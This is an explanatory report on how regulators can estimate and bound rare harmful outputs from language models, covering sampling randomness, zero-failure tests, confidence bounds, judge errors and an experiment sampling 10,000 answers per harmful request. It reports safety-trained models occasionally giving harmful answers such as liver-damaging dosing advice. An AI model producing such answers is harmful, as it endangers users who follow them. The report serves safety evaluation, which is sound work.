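# How regulators should assess harms that an AI model produces only occasionally

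## Why an occasional harm is hard to regulate

Generative AI models produce text, images or other content in response to a request. The most widely used are language models, which run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful advice, and the training usually works but sometimes fails. A chatbot may answer a question about painkillers correctly many thousands of times and then, when asked the same question again, recommend a dose that would damage someone's liver.

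Regulators have long dealt with products that fail occasionally. If a factory makes a few faulty kettles, an inspector can take them off the shelf. But all users of a language model share the same model, and every use carries a small probability of harm, so there is no faulty unit to remove. A regulator has to decide how large that probability may be, and what evidence can show that a model stays within that limit.

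### How one request gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. That token joins the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

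P(answer | request) = p(t₁ | request) × p(t₂ | request, t₁) × p(t₃ | request, t₁, t₂) × …

An unlikely word near the start of a reply can change the rest of it. Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts and with a refusal the rest of the time. If half of the replies that open with "Sure" give real instructions, the request produces a harmful output once in 20,000 attempts on average.

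Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same answer, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The answers varied because computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and a server changes that order according to how many requests it handles at once. When the engineers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed,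 all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

Switching off the randomness in a model's output would make complaints easier to check, but it would not remove rare failures. Each exact request would then either always fail or never fail, and a user who phrased the question slightly differently might send one that always fails.

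### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A harmful output can be rare for two quite different reasons, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat them as two axes of safety testing: which inputs lead to harm, and how the outputs vary for any one input. Two terms keep them apart. The per-prompt probability is the chance that one fixed input yields a harmful output when the model answers it again. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs that real users send. Together they give the failure rate, the share of uses that end in a defined harmful output:

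failure rate per output = sum over all inputs of (share of the input in the deployment distribution × its per-prompt probability)

Two imaginary chatbots answer questions about painkillers. Chatbot A recommends a dangerous dose whenever a user misspells a certain brand name in a particular way, which happens in one question in 100,000. Chatbot B gives the dangerous dose in response to any painkiller question with a probability of one in 100,000. The failure rates are equal, but A's failure is much easier to reproduce. An investigator who has the wording of a complaint can trigger it at the first attempt, and the provider can repair it. However, a tester who never thinks of the misspelling will miss it, however often he repeats the ordinary question. Any painkiller question can reveal B's failure, but a tester must ask about 100,000 times to expect to see it once. An investigator who retries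 a complaint against B will therefore almost certainly see a correct answer.

Real models mix the two. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request can shift its per-prompt probability by several orders of magnitude, so a reassuring figure for one wording says little about its neighbours. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use three measures of the risk in deployment. One is the highest per-prompt probability among the n inputs that users send, which shows how bad the single worst input is. Another is the fraction of inputs whose per-prompt probability exceeds some threshold, which picks out inputs that fail routinely. The last is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n inputs once:

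1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the per-prompt probability of input i. A model like B scores well on the routine-failure measure and badly on this one once n is large, because its low probabilities add up.

Researchers often study one source of rarity by holding the other fixed. Angell and colleagues fix the input and vary the output. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, always take the most probable token, so all the rarity comes from the inputs, which they generate artificially. Their probabilities hold only for that mix of inputs and a stated threshold of severity, and the researchers warn against reading these as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that developers mostly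 choose difficult or adversarial inputs for ordinary safety tests. Such tests are good at finding possible failures but give poor estimates of how often those failures will occur.

### Scale and units

If a service produces a billion outputs a day and one in a million is harmful, it produces about 1,000 harmful outputs a day. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University, reports that by mid-2025 more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT and sending it over 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message gets one reply, the same failure rate would mean more than 2,500 harmful replies a day, or more than 900,000 a year. ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion active users, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

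These numbers are averages, and an average of one failure a day does not mean a failure every day. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. In a footnote, they equate the average count with the chance of at least one harmful output, which works only when the average is far below one. The chance here is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of days have no harmful output. If a provider averages 1,000 failures a day and the failures are independent of one another, it will in practice have at least one every day. A law that banned the output outright would then put that provider in breach every day.

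Tests before release cover far fewer queries than a deployed model receives. Typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues. A failure that occurs in one of every million outputs has about a 0.1% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 test outputs, so a tester should expect a clean result from a dangerous model as well as from a safe one.

The unit used to express a failure rate affects how large it looks as much as the volume does. The table below expresses the same failure rate in several units, assuming ten outputs per conversation. The average user's 1,300 outputs a year come from dividing the UNU figures. The heavy user has 1,000 conversations a year, or about three a day.

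| Unit | The same failure rate |
|---|---|
| Per output | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Per conversation | 1 in 100,000 |
| Per average user and year | about 1 in 770 |
| Per heavy user and year | about 1 in 100 |
| Whole service, per day | about 2,500 failures |

The heavy user's figure is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000, just under 1%. A provider will be inclined to quote the top row and a campaigner the bottom one, and both are correct. Converting one row to another requires information that is often missing from published rates. For example, Williams and colleagues state rates per 100,000 but grade only one reply in each conversation they sample. To turn their figures into a rate per whole conversation, a reader would need to know how long conversations are and whether failures cluster within them. For a system that works continuously on its own, a rate per hour may be the only sensible one.

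A person's exposure also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows users sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Such a user's yearly chance of encountering a rare failure rises by about half, even though the failure rate per output stays the same.

These calculations assume that failures are spread evenly over users, which is realistic for chatbot B but wrong for chatbot A. When rare inputs cause the failures, the harm falls on the people who write those inputs, who might speak a less common language or be in a mental health crisis. Most heavy users would then never see a failure, while a small group would encounter failures repeatedly. A yearly average per user would hide this difference.

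### Why a rate alone settles nothing

A regulator needs three quantities besides the failure rate. Severity is how bad the harm is when it happens. Exposure is how often the system is used and how many people it reaches. The tolerable rate is the highest failure rate that an authority or provider has decided to accept for a given harm. A chatbot that gets a shop's opening hours wrong once in 1,000 answers is a nuisance. A chatbot that recommends a liver-damaging dose once in a million answers may be intolerable if it serves a billion people, but perhaps acceptable in a small clinic where a nurse reads every answer first.

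The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition contains no number. It also concerns harm, whereas laboratories count outputs, and a reader who receives dangerous advice may know better or check the leaflet. If one reader in 50 followed the advice, a failure rate of one per million outputs would mean one poisoning per 50 million outputs. Researchers can estimate the rate of bad outputs, but they usually know far less about how many readers act on them.

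Even the count of harmful outputs depends on the cut-off used by the judge, the person or program that labels each output as harmful or not. Angell and colleagues used a program that scores outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. If they had counted only scores of 1, the failure rate would have stayed the same or fallen, with no change in any model.

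Some harms hardly fit the scheme. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* observes that the word "risk" suggests quantities, yet the AI Act also applies it to fundamental rights, which require qualitative judgement. There is no agreed scale for weighing one case of discrimination against a number of useful answers. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes fitting the law's requirements to how severe and how uncertain each risk is. This seems sensible, but someone must still decide how much harm may remain, because measuring how often a model fails cannot determine what failure rate is tolerable.

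### Three legal settings

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as product safety legislation at heart. To decide whether a system is safe enough to sell, an assessor has to predict how it will behave across all its future uses, so a failure rate is close to what the assessor needs. But the procedure covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and *Risk levels*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, places customer service chatbots among the many applications that face few rules or none. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the high-risk rules, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards'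 *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products.

Consumer protection law starts instead with a particular person and something that has already happened to them. It forbids traders to mislead their customers, and the related law of product liability compensates people injured by a defective product. A court or agency has to decide whether this consumer was wronged, and 999,999 correct answers to other people do not compensate the person with the damaged liver. The failure rate can still be used as evidence, for example of whether the provider advertised honestly or could have known about the danger. But the court or agency first has to establish what the chatbot told this user, and asking a model like chatbot B the same question again will not reveal that.

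Platform law concerns the conduct of a whole service. The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online intermediaries, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks that their services create. The regulator asks whether the service fails systematically, meaning that a flaw in its design or operation causes the harmful items. One dangerous answer is little evidence of such a flaw. Even a thousand a day might be unavoidable in a carefully run service, or might result from a filter that the provider never switched on for some languages, and the regulator cannot tell which from the count alone. The Act also fits AI awkwardly because legislators wrote it mainly for services that carry or find other people's content, whereas a chatbot generates its own.

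### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who works from limited evidence can make the mistake of approving a system that is too dangerous or rejecting one that is acceptable. Statisticians call the chance of the first mistake the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk.

Suppose an authority sets the tolerable rate for dangerous dosing advice at one per 100,000 outputs. It tests 10,000 outputs and approves a model only if none is harmful. A model with ten times the tolerable rate then has a 37% chance of approval, while a model with half the tolerable rate has a 5% chance of rejection. If the authority tests 50,000 outputs and still allows no failures, the dangerous model's chance of approval drops below 1%, but the acceptable model's chance of rejection rises to 22%. To reduce both errors, the authority must test far more outputs and allow a few failures. With 500,000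 outputs and up to five failures allowed, the dangerous model practically never passes and the acceptable one fails about 4% of the time, but the judge must label all 500,000 outputs to assess one kind of harm.

Wrongly approving a model and wrongly rejecting one harm different people. A wrong approval harms users, a few at a time, and some of them will never connect the injury with the advice. A wrong rejection loses the provider sales, and it also harms people who would have got a correct answer about their medicine and now guess, or ask a system that no authority has examined. These people are hard for a regulator to see, because nobody files a complaint about an answer they never received. How the authority should balance the two errors depends on the severity of the harm. It has good reason to turn away some acceptable models when bad advice can destroy a liver, but almost none when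 the mistake is a shop's opening hours.

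## How many tests it takes to bound a rare failure

A regulator that tolerates one harmful output per 1,000 has to decide how many harmless outputs justify approval. The calculation is simple if the tester draws questions at random from those the model will receive in deployment, the model answers each once, and the judge never errs. Real tests rarely meet these conditions, and failing to meet them can affect the result more than the number of questions does.

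### The zero-failure test

A model with failure rate p per output gives a harmless answer with probability 1 − p, and n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The authority wants a model at the limit to have only a small chance, α, of producing such a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

A model passes a zero-failure test only if it produces no failures in a fixed number of trials. For a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 and an α of 5%, ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = −2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, so the model must produce 2,995 outputs without a failure.

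| Limit (failures per output) | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Cutting the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

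After n trials without a failure, the formula also gives the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, this bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to medical readers in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read reports of zero complications. A surgeon whose last 300 patients had no complications can rule out a complication rate above about 1 in 100, but cannot rule out 1 in 200.

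The 95% confidence level means that a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. It doesn't mean that an approved model has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how many bad models providers submit.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, should change an estimate of a model's failure rate. The example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. A clean result cuts the odds that the model fails once in 100 outputs, rather than once in 200, by a factor of nearly 14. It cuts the odds of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only 23%, and a single harmful output would raise those odds by 54%. Kaur examined eight test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for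 rare, catastrophic ones.

### When some trials fail

Failures during a test do not make the result useless. The standard method for such cases is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper bound, after k failures in n trials, is the rate p at which a result that good or better would have probability α:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With k = 0 the sum shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, the zero-failure formula.

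Suppose a tester finds 3 harmful outputs in 10,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 7.8 in 10,000, so the model meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. The 95% lower bound is about 0.8 in 10,000. A limit of 1 in 2,000, or 5 in 10,000, falls between the two bounds, so the test result would not establish whether the model met it. The outcome would then depend on whether the provider had to prove that the model met the limit or the authority had to prove that it didn't.

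Published intervals often split the 5% between the two ends. With no failures, the upper end of this two-sided version is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, so a reader comparing two reports should check which version each one uses. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that an ordinary bootstrap or Student interval collapses to a range from zero to zero when the sample contains no failures, so ten clean answers would seem to prove that the model never fails. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this, but it is conservative. Its lower bound is of little help to an investigator who wants to prove that a rare harm exists because, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it often stays at zero unless the sample is extremely large.

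### What a strict test costs the provider

A zero-failure test protects users well but often rejects models that meet the limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a test of 2,995 trials, a model whose true failure rate is half the limit passes with probability 0.9995^2,995, or about 22%, so the producer's risk is 78%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) reports the same 22% for a limit of 1 in 100, because the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of the true rate to the limit. A model whose rate is a tenth of the limit still fails the test about a quarter of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a rate about 58 times below the limit.

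The table below shows how much it helps to use a larger sample and permit a few failures. In every test, a model with a failure rate at the limit of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing, so the consumer's risk stays the same.

| Failures allowed | Outputs tested | Chance that a model at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
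| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% |
| 20 | about 29,100 | 94% |

Inspectors of manufactured goods make the same trade-off in acceptance sampling. For AI outputs, the extra trials take little computing but a good deal of judging. An authority that approves a chatbot after seeing 20 dangerous answers will also find its decision harder to defend politically than one that saw none, even though both tests protect users equally well against a model whose failure rate is at the limit.

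### Which questions the test asks

Testers often use a small set of questions and ask each one many times. This works for chatbot B, which fails at random. But chatbot A fails only on one misspelling, so a tester learns no more from asking it a correctly spelt question 2,995 times than from asking once. Testers rarely know which kind of model they are testing, so it is safer to use a new question for every trial.

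Statisticians measure the information lost to repetition with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike answers to the same prompt are than answers to different prompts. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With a ρ of 0.258, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, 8,830 answers to 350 prompts were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

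Different questions can also be too similar. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates.

All three studies concern outcomes common enough to vary within the sample. When tests find no cases of a rare harm, the tester cannot estimate ρ because the answers don't vary, and must either assume a value or avoid repetition.

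Even independent test questions may not represent the questions users ask. Suppose that 1% of real questions arrive in a language other than English, in which the chatbot fails once in 100 answers, and that it never fails in any other language. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 answers. A test in English will find no failures, whether it covers 3,000 questions or 3 million. The formula still gives an upper bound, but only on the failure rate for questions in English.

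*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) makes this dependence explicit. The researchers generate conversations from a network of related questions, some chosen to imitate an attacker who adapts to refusals, and bound the chance of a catastrophic answer with 95% confidence. For the worst model, under one of their distributions, the lower bound reached 70%. This is strong evidence that the model is vulnerable to such attackers, but it does not mean that at least 70% of ordinary conversations would produce a catastrophic answer.

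Test results are harder to apply to real use when a system acts over many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. A tester starts it ten times from just before each milestone, and it fails every time. If each failed attempt in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, the tester can certify from these 40 failures, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts. An attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that 1% limit over only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more capable in deployment than it was from the prepared starting points, which the test cannot check.

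### Testing until something passes

A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test. If a provider submits 14 slightly different versions, all at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. An authority that sees only the passing test will wrongly think it has 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below the limit.

Extending a test after a bad result has a similar effect. Suppose a provider plans 2,995 trials, finds one failure, and continues to 4,742 trials because a test of that size allows one failure. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass either test alone about 5% of the time. Letting the provider extend the first test into the second raises that chance to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

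An authority can require providers to register each test in advance and report every attempt. It can also use statistical methods that allow for repeated looks at the data. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. Such intervals are generally wider than those for a fixed sample, so a tester who wants to be free to stop early needs more trials for the same precision.

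A provider acts responsibly when it repairs a model and tests it again. But a repair can introduce a new fault, so the provider cannot automatically count clean trials from before the repair as evidence about the repaired model.

### Errors by the judge

Suppose a test produces 100,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful. The judge catches all 10 but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless outputs, which adds about 100 false flags. A tester who counted all 110 flags as failures would report about 11 times the true failure rate.

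The general formula appears in Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*:

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × failure rate

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. When failures are rare, false positives far outnumber true positives. With this judge, even a model that never produces harmful outputs would fail the 2,995-trial test 95% of the time.

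Missed harms instead make the failure rate look lower than it is. If a judge never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the harmful outputs, 2,995 outputs without a flag show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500.

Automated judges both raise false alarms and miss violations in practice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated judges at the education company MagicSchool, where false alarms became the main problem once the product had matured. Even a 1% false positive rate produced enough false alarms to hide the few real failures and overwhelm the analysts who reviewed flags. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four language-model judges with human labels on human rights questions and found that three missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one judge, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by 14 to 1 or more until the researchers added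 worked examples to its instructions. Fanar's own safety filter also blocked it from assessing many of the worst outputs. The two findings are compatible because a judge that misses many violations in a test set can still raise mostly false alarms in a service where violations are rare.

Feng and colleagues correct for these errors with a small set of human-labelled outputs. The tester uses this set to estimate the judge's two rates, adjusts the pass mark to match, and then makes it stricter to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a similar correction to reported accuracy. The approach suits common failures but works poorly for rare ones. The main illustration in *Noisy but Valid* uses a limit of 25% with 100 human labels. To estimate a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 1 in 10,000, a tester would need human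 labels on about 384,000 harmless outputs, nearly four times the number of outputs in the example's whole test.

Having people read the 110 flagged outputs and discard the false alarms takes far less work. This doesn't catch the harms that were never flagged, and the only direct way to bound those is to have people label a random sample of the unflagged outputs. The rule of three applies to that sample too, so people would have to label 30,000 unflagged outputs and find no harm in any of them to show that at most about 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

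### The limits of testing

Engineers met the same difficulty decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In 1993 two papers argued that testing cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that such systems require. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years. A single failure would also give a very poor estimate of the rate.

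Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. If a program has run for t hours without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge can give it only a 50% chance of running another t hours without failure. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must therefore first see the program run for a billion hours without failure.

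Finding and fixing faults does not remove the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Early on, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure the program had reached by then. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less.

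This argument applies only partly to chatbots. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. A provider can also test a chatbot quickly by running many copies at once. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million outputs, which ChatGPT produced in less than two minutes in mid-2025.

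Judging the outputs is much slower. A person labelling one output a minute would need 50,000 hours to label 3 million. A service of that size may also need a stricter limit. By the rule of three, a provider that wants to show an average of at most one failure a day must examine about three days' worth of outputs and find no failures. To do this before release, it would also have to predict what users will ask.

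More efficient methods include importance sampling, which samples inputs that are likely to cause failures more often and then corrects the estimate for this. Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with logical analysis of a program's code. In their example, one logical check establishes what the program does on 99.43% of inputs, and the tester samples only the rest. Their tool works only on deterministic programs with simple whole-number arithmetic, so it cannot be used on language models. An engineer might still use it on simple software around one, such as a dose calculator.

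### Adding earlier evidence

A regulator usually has some evidence about a model before testing it. The provider may have tested earlier versions, or millions of people may have used them. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can use this evidence to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates (the prior), then update them with the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends this approach for cases in which nobody has yet observed a failure. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately cautious bound can mislead people who use it in later decisions.

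A provider might choose a prior that favours its own model. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) sets out conservative Bayesian inference, which limits this freedom. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates with the least favourable prior consistent with them.

For example, an assessor might be 90% sure, from experience with earlier versions, that a chatbot's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 outputs. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 with probability 90% and just above the limit of 1 in 1,000 with probability 10%. About 830 outputs without a failure would then make the assessor 95% sure that the model meets the limit. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need about 3,270, which is more than the ordinary zero-failure test requires. Most of the saving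 comes from the initial belief, so the authority should examine the grounds for that belief as carefully as it examines the test.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian methods but doubted that software developers could often justify such strong beliefs. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no knowledge of it should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases, the chance that the next one falls short is still 1 in 12. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted way to measure similarity between programs. The same doubt applies to a language model after retraining.

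Researchers on self-driving cars have proposed gathering the missing evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an approach in which a developer limits exposure at first and expands it as failure-free use accumulates. This can eventually support strong safety claims, but the first users bear part of the risk of testing.

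### Official guidance in 2026

According to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to automated tests of language models in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims broader than their tests support, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

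Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft focuses too much on average performance. The researchers ask evaluators to run each task several times and to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as the mean. In their own study, they ran every task five times. Five runs can show whether an agent is erratic but are too few to bound a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

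A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already urged evaluators to treat test questions as a sample from a larger population. A regulator interested in future use needs the broader measure, which is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds variation. The statistical models that Keller and colleagues recommend can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, describes two sets of tasks on which models averaged about 83%. Models were fairly consistent on each question in one set but varied more from question to question, while in the other set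 they were less consistent when repeating a question. Chatbots A and B differ in the same way, although the errors in NIST's example are far from rare.

NAAIMES, an international network whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. It tells evaluators to check that they have enough test items for their purpose and to compare automated judges with human judgements on a representative sample. However, it mainly covers tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or how to interpret results, so it doesn't tell an evaluator what a set of tests with no failures proves about a rare harm.

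## What laboratory experiments show about rare harmful outputs

In most safety tests, a model gets each question once. StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests that laboratories often use, contains 313 prompts. Kaur calculates that a test of this size has a 73.1% chance of finding no failures if the model fails once in 1,000 outputs. Several research groups have tried to measure the failures that such tests miss, either by sampling far more outputs or by inferring rare failures from more common ones.

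### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues sent the 313 requests to five open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download. The developers had trained all five to refuse dangerous requests, and the researchers used no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round that training. They first took one answer to each request at temperature zero, then sampled 10,000 to each at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. That made more than 3 million answers per model.

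| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so it does not give a failure rate. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time has a 63% chance of being counted. The table shows that Llama-3.1-8B can give harmful answers to most of the requests, but such answers may still be very rare for any given request.

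The ranking of the models also changed with the number of answers sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers sampled few answers, but to more requests when they sampled about 1,000. A regulator comparing two chatbots therefore has to choose a number of answers that matches how people will use them.

If the automated judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would appear in the right-hand column even for a model that never failed. Olmo's figure was 17.9%, which suggests that false alarms were much rarer on its answers. False alarms could still be more common on answers from a model that refuses less clearly.

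### How importance sampling saves work

Sampling 3 million answers per model is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by using importance sampling on outputs. The tester samples answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration.

The researchers make the copy by adjusting the model's internal activity so that it refuses less. The copy writes k answers to the request, and the judge labels each answer xᵢ as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0). The tester then calculates the probability of each answer under the original model, p(xᵢ), and under the copy, q(xᵢ). The ratio of the two is the answer's weight, and the estimate is the average of the weighted labels:

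estimated per-prompt probability = (1/k) × sum over i from 1 to k of [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the copy gives it once in five. The answer's weight is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. A tester who took 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

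The saving depends on how the copy is altered. An ideal copy would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does, but nobody can build one without already knowing what those answers are. A heavily altered copy often writes harmful answers, but they are ones the original would hardly ever write. Most of its answers then get tiny weights, and the few with large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues blended the copy with the original to keep the two similar, and used 10% of the requests to choose the best settings.

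The researchers' estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The researchers also tested the method on flattery and invented facts, using two models and 20 leading questions for each fault. It worked for both but helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

The researchers could check this agreement only where direct sampling finds failures, and they left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Even the direct estimates are rough for rare failures. If one of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Some published estimates are far too low for direct sampling to confirm. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is 5 in a trillion, so a tester would need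 about 200 billion answers to expect a single failure.

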